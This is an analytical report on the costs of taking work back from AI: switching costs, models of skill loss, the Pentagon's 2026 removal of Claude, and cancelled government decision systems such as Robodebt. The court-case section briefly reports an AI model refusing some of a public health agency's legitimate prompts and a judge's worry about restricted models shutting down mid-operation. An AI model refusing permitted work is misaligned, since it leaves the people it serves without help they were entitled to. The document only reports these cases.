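*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of changing supplier. Farrell and Klemperer say a customer faces a switching cost when it has to duplicate an investment specific to its current supplier, such as equipment, a working relationship or the effort of learning to use a product. The insurer that goes back to having people handle its claims is mainly changing how it works rather than its supplier, but it also has to pay again for things it once had.

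The table gives fictional costs for an orderly return in the fifth year, with the AI still settling claims during the nine months of preparation.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | £5,000 for each of 34 handlers | £170,000 |
| Training | Half a year's pay for each handler before they can work alone | £850,000 |
| Teachers | Experienced handlers on loan from other firms | £215,000 |
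| Procedures | A new manual, letter templates and lists of surveyors | £350,000 |
| Recertification | £2,500 each for exams and licences | £85,000 |
| Lost output | For 13 weeks the new handlers settle a quarter fewer claims than they should, and an outside firm settles the missing 2,760 or so at £120 each | £330,000 |
| Total | | £2,000,000 |

Some parts of going back would be much harder in other occupations. Many US states require claims adjusters to hold a licence, but getting one takes far less time than requalifying as a surgeon or an airline pilot.

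Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned to use two programs can switch between them freely, whereas someone who rents equipment pays to return it each time they change supplier. Most of the insurer's £2 million looks like a learning cost, which it would pay only once. But people lose skills and organisations lose knowledge, so if the insurer gave the claims back to an AI for another five years, it would have to pay much of the £2 million again to take them back a second time.

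The insurer also has to compete with rivals that keep their AI. Its 34 extra salaries cost £1.7 million a year. If one customer in ten makes a claim each year, its 52,000 claims come from 520,000 policies, so the salaries add about £3.30 to the price of each policy. Many customers wouldn't notice, and some might gladly pay it to have a person handle their claim. A translation agency would be much worse off, because it sells little except labour and its rivals' prices could fall below what it pays its staff.

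Economists have mostly estimated switching costs for ordinary products. Farrell and Klemperer cite one study that estimated the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4% of a customer's loan, and another that estimated the implicit cost of changing breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data. The cereal figure must largely reflect habit or taste, which suggests that a company's reluctance to give up a familiar system could also exceed any cost in its budget.

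### Lock-in across an industry

Lock-in means that earlier choices have made switching unattractive, even if a better option exists. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how a whole market can become locked in through a series of sensible decisions.

In Arthur's model, companies arrive one at a time and each permanently picks one of two technologies. Half prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more companies use it. Suppose new insurers are choosing between claims handlers and AI. Each values its favourite at 20 points more than the alternative, and every existing user of a method adds one point to its value. At first, each insurer picks its favourite. Once AI is more than 20 users ahead, even insurers that prefer claims handlers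 choose AI, and its lead grows with every arrival. If enough insurers arrive, one method is certain to get such a lead, but which one depends on the random order in which they arrive.

A small subsidy can't reverse this. If AI is 50 users ahead, an insurer that prefers people would need a subsidy of more than 30 points to choose people, and the next such insurer would need at least 31. Arthur (1983) warned in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology could drive out the winner.

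Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop the keys of early typewriters from jamming. Manufacturers, teachers and typists adopted it, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Farrell and Klemperer report that other economists doubt QWERTY is much worse than the alternatives.

Arthur's model helps explain why the £2 million might grow as other insurers adopt AI and the industry stops training handlers, although it doesn't directly describe an insurer thinking about a return, because the companies in it never reconsider. For a while, the labour market would tend to reduce the cost. Arthur notes that a technology's popularity can raise the price of what it needs, and a fall in use should lower that price. Just after a whole industry has cut its handlers, experienced ones would be easy to find and fairly cheap to hire,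 but ten years later many would have retired.

A return could also fail because every firm waits for another to go first. Farrell and Klemperer describe two versions of this problem. Horses tied together don't wander far, because none can move alone and they have no obvious direction to agree on. Penguins hesitate to dive for fish because the first one in is most exposed to predators. Insurers are more like the penguins, since the first to rehire would pay to revive the training courses and its rivals could later hire the graduates. A very large insurer might go first anyway, because it would hire most of the graduates itself.

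Farrell and Klemperer also caution that "lock-in is seldom absolute", and that keeping an old system can be the right choice. A system that works with everything around it has a real advantage, which is a good reason for a firm to keep it.

### How much worse a system can be before it pays to leave

Suppose going back to people costs R once, and keeping the AI costs x more per year than using people. This x is the difference in total cost, including wrong settlements, the AI's fees and the handlers' salaries. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn by investing its money elsewhere.

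If the firm returns the work to people, it gains x at the end of every year from then on. A gain of x in n years is worth x/(1 + r)ⁿ today, and the whole series adds up to x/r. The return is therefore worthwhile only if x/r is greater than R, or

x > rR.

A firm that follows this rule will keep a system that is worse than people by up to rR a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the insurer, whose R is £2 million, would tolerate a shortfall of up to £200,000 a year. If the AI could not run during the nine months of preparation, for instance because the vendor cut off the service on receiving notice, outside firms would have to settle about 33,000 claims at £120 each. That would raise R to about £6 million and the tolerable shortfall to about £600,000 a year.

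Salaries can matter more than switching costs. Suppose the AI costs the insurer £300,000 a year and the 34 handlers who would replace it cost £1.7 million. The AI is then the better choice unless its mistakes cost over £1.4 million a year more than the handlers' would. Because of switching costs, the insurer should keep the AI until that extra cost reaches £1.6 million, which is only £200,000 higher. An insurer that keeps the AI when the extra cost is below £1.4 million isn't locked in, because it would make the same choice if switching were free.

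The rule assumes a very patient firm. If the directors count only the benefits of the next five years, x has to exceed about £530,000 before they will spend £2 million.

A vendor can also profit from rR. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two suppliers compete for a customer who will need the product twice. Each supply costs £100, and changing supplier costs the customer £30, so the winner can charge almost £130 the second time. Competition for that later profit drives the first price down to £70, so the customer pays £200 in total, which is the cost of supplying the product twice. Farrell and Klemperer call this a bargain followed by a rip-off, and they think customers usually do worse than the simple model implies. If no other AI could do the insurer's work, its vendor could raise the price until using the AI was £200,000 a year worse for the insurer than using people. If another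 vendor's AI could do the work, the cost of switching to it would cap the price at a lower level. An insurer that can't afford to return to people can therefore still be in a strong position to negotiate with its vendor.

### Why uncertainty widens the gap

Adopting the AI also cost money. If installation cost £1 million, the same rule meant the insurer would adopt the AI only if it was better than people by more than £100,000 a year. When the AI is between £100,000 a year better and £200,000 a year worse than people, an insurer keeps whichever it already uses. Two insurers with identical prospects can therefore work in different ways because of what each did years ago, an effect economists call hysteresis.

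Uncertainty makes the gap wider. Suppose the AI is now £300,000 a year worse than people, so the simple rule favours going back to people. In a year the vendor will release a new version, which is equally likely to remove the shortfall permanently or to double it, so the average shortfall stays at £300,000. Waiting costs the insurer £300,000 but lets it keep a year's earnings on the £2 million it would spend on going back, worth £200,000. There is also an even chance that it will never have to spend the £2 million, which is worth another £1 million. The insurer does better to wait, and should go back at once only if this year's shortfall exceeds £1.2 million, six times the threshold that applies without uncertainty.

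Firms are slow to adopt a system for the same reason. Economists compare adopting or abandoning a system to using a financial option, because a firm that commits gives up the chance to wait and see what happens. They calculate that the gap between the conditions under which firms adopt a system and those under which they abandon it can be wide even if the costs of entering and leaving are small.

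*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, an analysis of such decisions, finds that the gap tends to widen as unrecoverable costs rise, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on the source of the uncertainty. Longer-lasting changes also make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave. A fault that the vendor can't fix is therefore a better reason to return work to people than an equally costly one that might disappear in the next update.

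Waiting is attractive in the example because going back would still cost £2 million after a year's wait. If the last people able to teach the work were about to retire, going back after that wait might cost £3 million, and the threshold for acting at once would fall from £1.2 million to £700,000. With AI there is nearly always a new version to wait for, and an insurer that ignores such a rise in cost will wait too long.

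### Two models in which skill and delegation affect each other

So far R has been a fixed sum, but it depends partly on how much skill people still have. Two models from 2026 give equations for how delegation and loss of skill reinforce each other, as they did for the Finnish accountants.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and gives some to an AI. The person's skill is θ, from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The two change over time according to

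dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

where θₐ is the AI's skill, Δ sets how fast unused skill decays and κ sets how fast the person's habits change. In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn from tasks they do themselves, and they learn more while they still make many mistakes. The loss from lack of practice is Δpθ, and the factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1. In the equation for delegation, the squared terms measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work. The person delegates more whenever the AI is better and less whenever they are better themselves.

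In the long run, the model settles at a fixed point, where neither skill nor delegation changes. Two fixed points are stable: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A third, called a saddle, lies between them, and the system moves toward it from some directions and away from it in others. A boundary runs through the saddle, and the side a person starts on determines which stable point they reach.

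With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. A person who starts out as skilled as this AI will eventually master the work if they initially delegate less than a third of it, and will lose the skill completely if they initially delegate more. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold for a person who matches it drops to one ninth.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI enlarges the set of starting points from which a person ends up with no skill. For any starting point short of the extremes, a good enough AI will tip the person into dependence. The person at first performs better than they would have without the AI, but later performs worse. In simulations, this reversal can come much later with a better AI, so dependence could look like success for years.

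The reversal depends on the model's optimistic assumption that anyone who keeps practising without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Real claims handlers stop improving before they are perfect. If an AI is better than the best of them, its users might never regret relying on it unless they lost access to it.

The trap also disappears if p stays fixed. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 20% of the work settles at a skill of two thirds, and someone who always delegates half settles at one third, wherever they start. If p falls to zero because an employer bans the AI, skill climbs back towards 1 from any level above zero. The low-skill outcome is stable only as long as people can choose to keep delegating. The trap explains why they wouldn't gradually return to doing the work themselves, but not whether an organisation could order them to.

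Three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea reached a bleaker conclusion. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use H for human capability, D for the share of tasks that people delegate and K for the AI's capability. (This is not the Park who wrote about stacked delegation.) Their equations, for a population of identical people, are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

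dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

where α is the rate of learning, β the rate of forgetting, γ how strongly people respond to a better AI, and δ the pressure to copy others who delegate. The small constant ε, normally 0.01, lets people learn a little even if they have no skill at all.

| | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stable outcomes (skill, delegation) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) if K is below 1; (0, 1) always |
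| Unstable corners | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 0), if ε is zero |
| Saddle | θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/[1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ] | Where D = α(1 − H)/[α(1 − H) + β] and D = γ(H − K)/δ, treating ε as zero |
| What increases delegation | The AI outperforms the person | The AI outperforms people, or other people delegate |

The paper's name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predator populations. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, which they call a critical threshold, and to 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised capability at K = 0.90 from 0.13 to 0.35, so in this model skill falls most when the AI is always available.

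The threshold appears in simulations of 100 people because random variation pushes some of them over the boundary early. It doesn't come from the equations themselves, whose behavior changes qualitatively only at K = 1. Its position probably also depends on the people's starting capability of about 0.8, since an AI above that level is better than most of them from the start.

To estimate K for real models, Park and colleagues divided the models' scores on four professional benchmarks by experts' scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a K of 0.96. Later models are stronger, and the measure has a maximum of 1, where the skilled outcome is no longer stable. Taken literally, the mathematical model now implies that any group that delegates according to performance will lose its skills. Park and colleagues say that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do at work, and they treat the scores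 as upper bounds.

### Whether the trap holds

Park and colleagues describe the state of no skill and full delegation as practically impossible to leave. They write that after a decade of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This follows from their assumption that people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. If ε is zero, a population with no skill can never learn, even after the AI is gone.

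The assumption that people with no skill can't learn is reasonable for advanced skills, since nobody learns calculus without algebra. But every claims handler once had no experience of claims, and learned from colleagues, manuals and courses. A model with this assumption can't explain how the first generation became skilled.

Even with ε at 0.01, the equations don't support the claim about centuries. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 time units for recovering from zero to a capability of 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.05. Solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The main text gives 77.8, apparently for a population that starts slightly above zero. If a unit is a month, 2,000 units would be 167 years, but 92 would be less than eight years.

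Outside teaching makes the constant larger. Without AI, the time to get from capability H₀ to H₁ is

t = ln{(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀)/[(1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε)]}/[α(1 + ε)].

The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 a year, chosen for illustration, and shows how long people would take to reach a capability of 0.8.

| Outside teaching (ε) | Starting from 0 | Starting from 0.05 | Starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | Never | 8.7 years | 2.8 years |
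| 0.01 | 11.9 years | 8.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 6.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.25 | 4.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.0 years |

Teaching makes a very large difference to people who have lost all their skill and a modest one to people who have kept half of it. Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships that keep ε above about 0.1.

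A larger ε still leaves the fixed point at no skill and full delegation, because the model multiplies all learning by 1 − D, so people who delegate everything learn nothing, however good the teaching. But an employer can send staff on a course even if an AI does all their daily work. With a term c(1 − H) added for such courses, capability under full delegation settles at c/(c + β) instead of zero, which is 0.25 when c is 0.01 and β is 0.03, the paper's baseline. If the AI then disappeared and the courses continued, capability would reach 0.5 in about 14 time units instead of 92.

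Huang and Vishnoi's model behaves much the same way if people can learn by studying the AI's work. The low-skill outcome rises from zero to bθₐ/(b + Δ), where b is the strength of this learning. With b = 1, Δ = 2 and an AI of skill θₐ = 0.8, people who delegate everything remain dependent but keep a skill of about 0.27, which they can build on.

For a single firm, these equations give little reason to think that lost skill is gone for good. The Finnish accountants had consultants, compulsory courses and an expert head of department, which together amount to a large ε. Permanent loss is a more serious prospect if the whole industry gives up the skill at once, because the teachers disappear too. The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have this effect.

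A slow recovery can still make a return too expensive. Suppose the insurer paid its 34 handlers £1.7 million a year while they relearned the job, and they settled no claims until their skill reached 0.8. Without outside teaching, that would cost about £4.8 million if they started at 0.5 and £14.8 million if they started at 0.05. At a discount rate of 10%, the insurer would keep an AI that was up to £480,000 a year worse than people in the first case, and nearly £1.5 million a year worse in the second. Both estimates are too high because real trainees settle some claims as they learn, but the threefold difference between them is due entirely to how much skill the insurer let its handlers lose.

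### Which numbers come from data

Huang and Vishnoi don't fit their model to real people, and they say it is meant to show the general shape of what could happen. Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting for several kinds of work, using

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time.

| Work | Loss used | Period | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
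| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying with an autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate is calculated from a single loss, so the formula will always reproduce that loss and the fit can't test the model. Some of the losses may not be forgetting. The maths students scored 17% lower than a control group, which could mean that they learned less to begin with. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell for unclear reasons. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. The GPS figure is Park and colleagues' own rough conversion of a correlation.

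The learning rate, α, matters more for a return, and the evidence for it is weaker. Park and colleagues set it to 1 for the four kinds of work in the table and to 0.05 in their simulations. Their only estimate from data is 0.013 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.038. It comes from 102 national maths scores in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits these scores well, but curriculum reforms and the pandemic also affected them, and Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish a cause. None of the countries gave up the internet, so the scores contain no recovery to measure. At 0.013 a year, with ε at 0.01, a child who began with no maths would need about 350 years to reach a capability of 0.5, so the estimate can't be a measure of how fast people learn.

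Park and colleagues say that present evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of two stable outcomes or a critical threshold. Testing those predictions would require following people long enough to see whether their skills collapse suddenly as AI improves, and whether those skills recover after the AI is withdrawn. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording the share of tasks that people delegate and regularly giving them a few to do alone. If their model is right, people who start close together but on opposite sides of the boundary should move steadily further apart. An organisation with good records could run most of this test on its own staff if it started while some of them could still do the work.

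## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems while using the model in a war with Iran. It had allowed six months for the removal, which took a little over seven.

### Claude's place in military work

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November Anthropic announced a partnership to bring the model to classified networks, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Its partners were Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that for more than a year Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on those networks.

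Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that armed forces use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In an article carried by Air Force Times in March, Reuters reported that Maven relied on many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Claude had much less authority than the invented insurer's claims system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to any weapon. The Pentagon therefore did not have to withdraw permission to fire when it removed Claude. Claude searched and summarised information, and people made the decisions, though it may have gained some real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, by influencing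 what those people saw.

Anthropic could not switch off the military's copy of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the company had no access to Claude once a national security system was running it. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military used the model, and its usage rules were only contract terms. The Pentagon, unlike Fable's users in June, could therefore keep Claude running until it had a substitute.

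### The dispute and the orders

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that it was making the same demand of four leading AI companies. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no vendor should restrict the military's lawful use of a critical technology.

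Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He threatened that if Anthropic didn't give way within three days, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

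On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. He gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon announced it two days later.

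OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It soon amended the agreement to add protections against domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). With the amendment, the Pentagon accepted some of the same restrictions that had led it to drop Anthropic.

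### Why people expected it to take longer

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Getting permission to use the new model on a classified network takes much longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

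Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Pentagon developers could lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Other users had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones. The studies of doctors and pilots don't cover this kind of skill loss.

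Many of the people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and others prepared to switch back. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Delay was a sensible bet for an individual office because the office would never have to pay for the move if the dispute ended. For the same reason, the insurer did better to wait for its vendor's next release.

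On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the work Claude was doing in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

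### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that one company's financial losses mattered less than letting the military choose its AI suppliers during a war.

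Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months to the day after the first orders. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation on 25 September, ruling two to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A milder problem arose in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix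 the problem. The monitoring software in the military version could not interrupt the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The case was still open in mid-November.

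The lawsuits affected the removal less than their prominence suggests. Lin ruled for Anthropic but wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the company could win both cases and still not get its military customer back. The lawsuits did keep a settlement or reversal possible, which gave reluctant staff a reason to go slowly.

### When Claude actually went

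Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. All the work in Maven had moved "months ago", he said, and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

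The BBC's other sources, former officials and contractors who were mostly anonymous, gave a different account of Maven. According to Genbeta's summary of their evidence, Claude was still in Maven after the end-of-August deadline, and the military used it to analyse intelligence and for operations against Iran until late September, about a week before the official's statement. Genbeta adds that nobody has explained why the department missed its deadline.

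Michael's overall figure is plausible. He spoke 195 days after the first orders, and at an even pace the last tenth of the work would have taken about 22 more days, until about 2 October. His claim about Maven is harder to accept. He had a stake in making the move look easy, although some of the BBC's sources had left the department and may not have known its latest position.

Both accounts could be true if they describe different parts of Maven. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that people who build applications on the company's software choose which model to use. Palantir might have moved Maven's own functions off Claude by early summer while some users' applications kept using it. That is a guess, but it would fit the March reports of staff putting off the change.

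Even in October, "stopped using" may have had a narrow meaning. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had told Lin's court that the designation it was reviewing did not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Systems that no longer run Claude may therefore include code that it helped write.

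### Time, cost and quality

The removal took 220 days, counting from Trump's order to the October statement. That is more than a month over the deadline but about three fifths of Saunders's lower estimate, and according to Michael, Maven took even less time. The estimate may have been too high. It also assumed that one replacement would be certified through the usual process, whereas Vincent calls this migration "fast-tracked", so the department may have shortened reviews that would normally take a year. If it did, the shorter reviews could have missed security faults that nobody has found yet.

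The cost of changing models is harder to judge because much of it was staff time and contractors' work. Saunders expected it to be substantial. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but neither figure measures that cost. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the Pentagon did not bear that loss.

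Opinions of the new models are favourable but come mostly from people with a stake in the change. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Sankar, whose company sells Maven, said the change had no effect on operations. By then the replacements were several months newer than the models that staff had defended in March, so users might have been just as pleased with a newer Claude. A better test would compare how many errors analysts found in the intelligence summaries before and after the change.

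One official told Vincent that with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, a portal that had never included Claude and didn't let people build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. The delay had more to do with the Pentagon's restrictions on its own software than with the change of vendor.

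Two months is too short to tell whether the withdrawal will last. Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model "in an array of sensitive contexts". Staff who prepared in March to switch back to Claude may still be able to, though the Pentagon would then be using it alongside several other models.

### What made it possible

The Pentagon replaced Claude with several other models. Sankar lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. By 2026 these were good enough that the military could stop using the model its staff preferred without giving up AI. But they weren't all ready at the start. OpenAI had a contract on the first day, but ChatGPT and Grok didn't join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil until 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

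The availability of rival models would probably not have been enough to remove Claude. Most of the users quoted in March thought Claude was better and that moving was a waste, so they were unlikely to have switched by choice. An order from the president and the defence secretary overrode their preference. "No one wants to end their career over this," one official told Reuters. The order also set a deadline. The department missed it, but without one, staff who were waiting for a settlement could have waited indefinitely. Few companies could force through a change that their own specialists opposed so strongly, so the speed of this removal is a poor guide to how long a firm with divided managers would take.

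Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". His reason, that any model might fall behind its competitors, did not depend on the merits of the dispute. In March, the aerospace company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude, since no part of its work depended on a single vendor. Having several vendors makes it easier to drop any one of them, but does not help an organisation that wants to drop them all.

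### Work that people did not take back

In these accounts, people took back only a small part of Claude's work. In March an official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using Excel for tasks Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Staff could still do this work after at most about 16 months with Claude on classified networks, but many had presumably done it by hand before Claude arrived. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how people who have never worked without AI would manage.

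Judging by Sankar's figures, a full return to planning without AI would be much harder. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work compared with four. To plan that many strikes every working day without AI, the military would need about 500 planners. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of Palantir's product, and it must include savings from Maven's older software as well as from language models. But even if Sankar overstates the saving tenfold, the Pentagon would need to find and train about 50 planners for work that one person now does in part of a day.

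The Pentagon did not try this, and its use of Maven is growing. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a large expansion of Maven licences took effect on 1 October, four days before the official said that Claude was gone.

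## Government decision systems that were cancelled

Public bodies have withdrawn authority from many automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or steers decisions about people or cases, whether or not it uses machine learning. Most were far simpler than Claude, but some had more authority than the Pentagon ever gave it. Governments in Australia and Michigan used two such systems to accuse nearly half a million people of owing money to the state, often without anyone checking the claims.

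### Sixty-one cancellations

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 occasions on which public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States paused or cancelled a decision system. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They recorded the apparent reasons for each cancellation, then studied 12 cases more closely and interviewed 23 people.

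Policing and the courts accounted for 32 of the systems. Twelve dealt with welfare benefits, mostly to detect fraud, and five with child protection. The rest were in education, immigration and a few other services. Only 31 had been in full use. Public bodies dropped 12 others during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition. These 18 provide little evidence about whether authority can be withdrawn, because it had not yet been delegated.

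| Reason for the cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
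| The company withdrew its product | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because most cancellations had more than one reason. Of the 19 cases counted as "legal action", nine were city council bans and ten were legal challenges, eight of them successful.

The most common reason for cancelling a system was that it did not help enough. Bristol City Council began using software to score the fraud risk of benefit claims in October 2014 and stopped in September 2020 because the software had found very little fraud and saved little work. By then the council was also receiving fewer claims and could check people's earnings against national records. According to The Guardian, about 20 British councils have dropped similar software.

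Redden and colleagues did not count the systems that governments kept, so their study can't be used to estimate how often governments cancel systems. Britain's benefits department, for example, was still using an algorithm to look for fraud in April 2026, after five years of criticism (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The search method probably also exaggerates the influence of the press, since cancellations that no journalist noticed were harder to find. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they often couldn't tell how much media coverage had contributed to a decision.

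### Robodebt

Centrelink, which pays Australian welfare benefits, had long compared the earnings people reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an employee looked into the case. In 2016 the government removed that step and had software average a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, the software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and send a debt notice. The recipient then had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips up to seven years old.

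Under the scheme soon known as Robodebt, Centrelink went from sending about 20,000 debt notices a year to sending, at one point, that many in a week. The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission. The government sought repayment from about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors.

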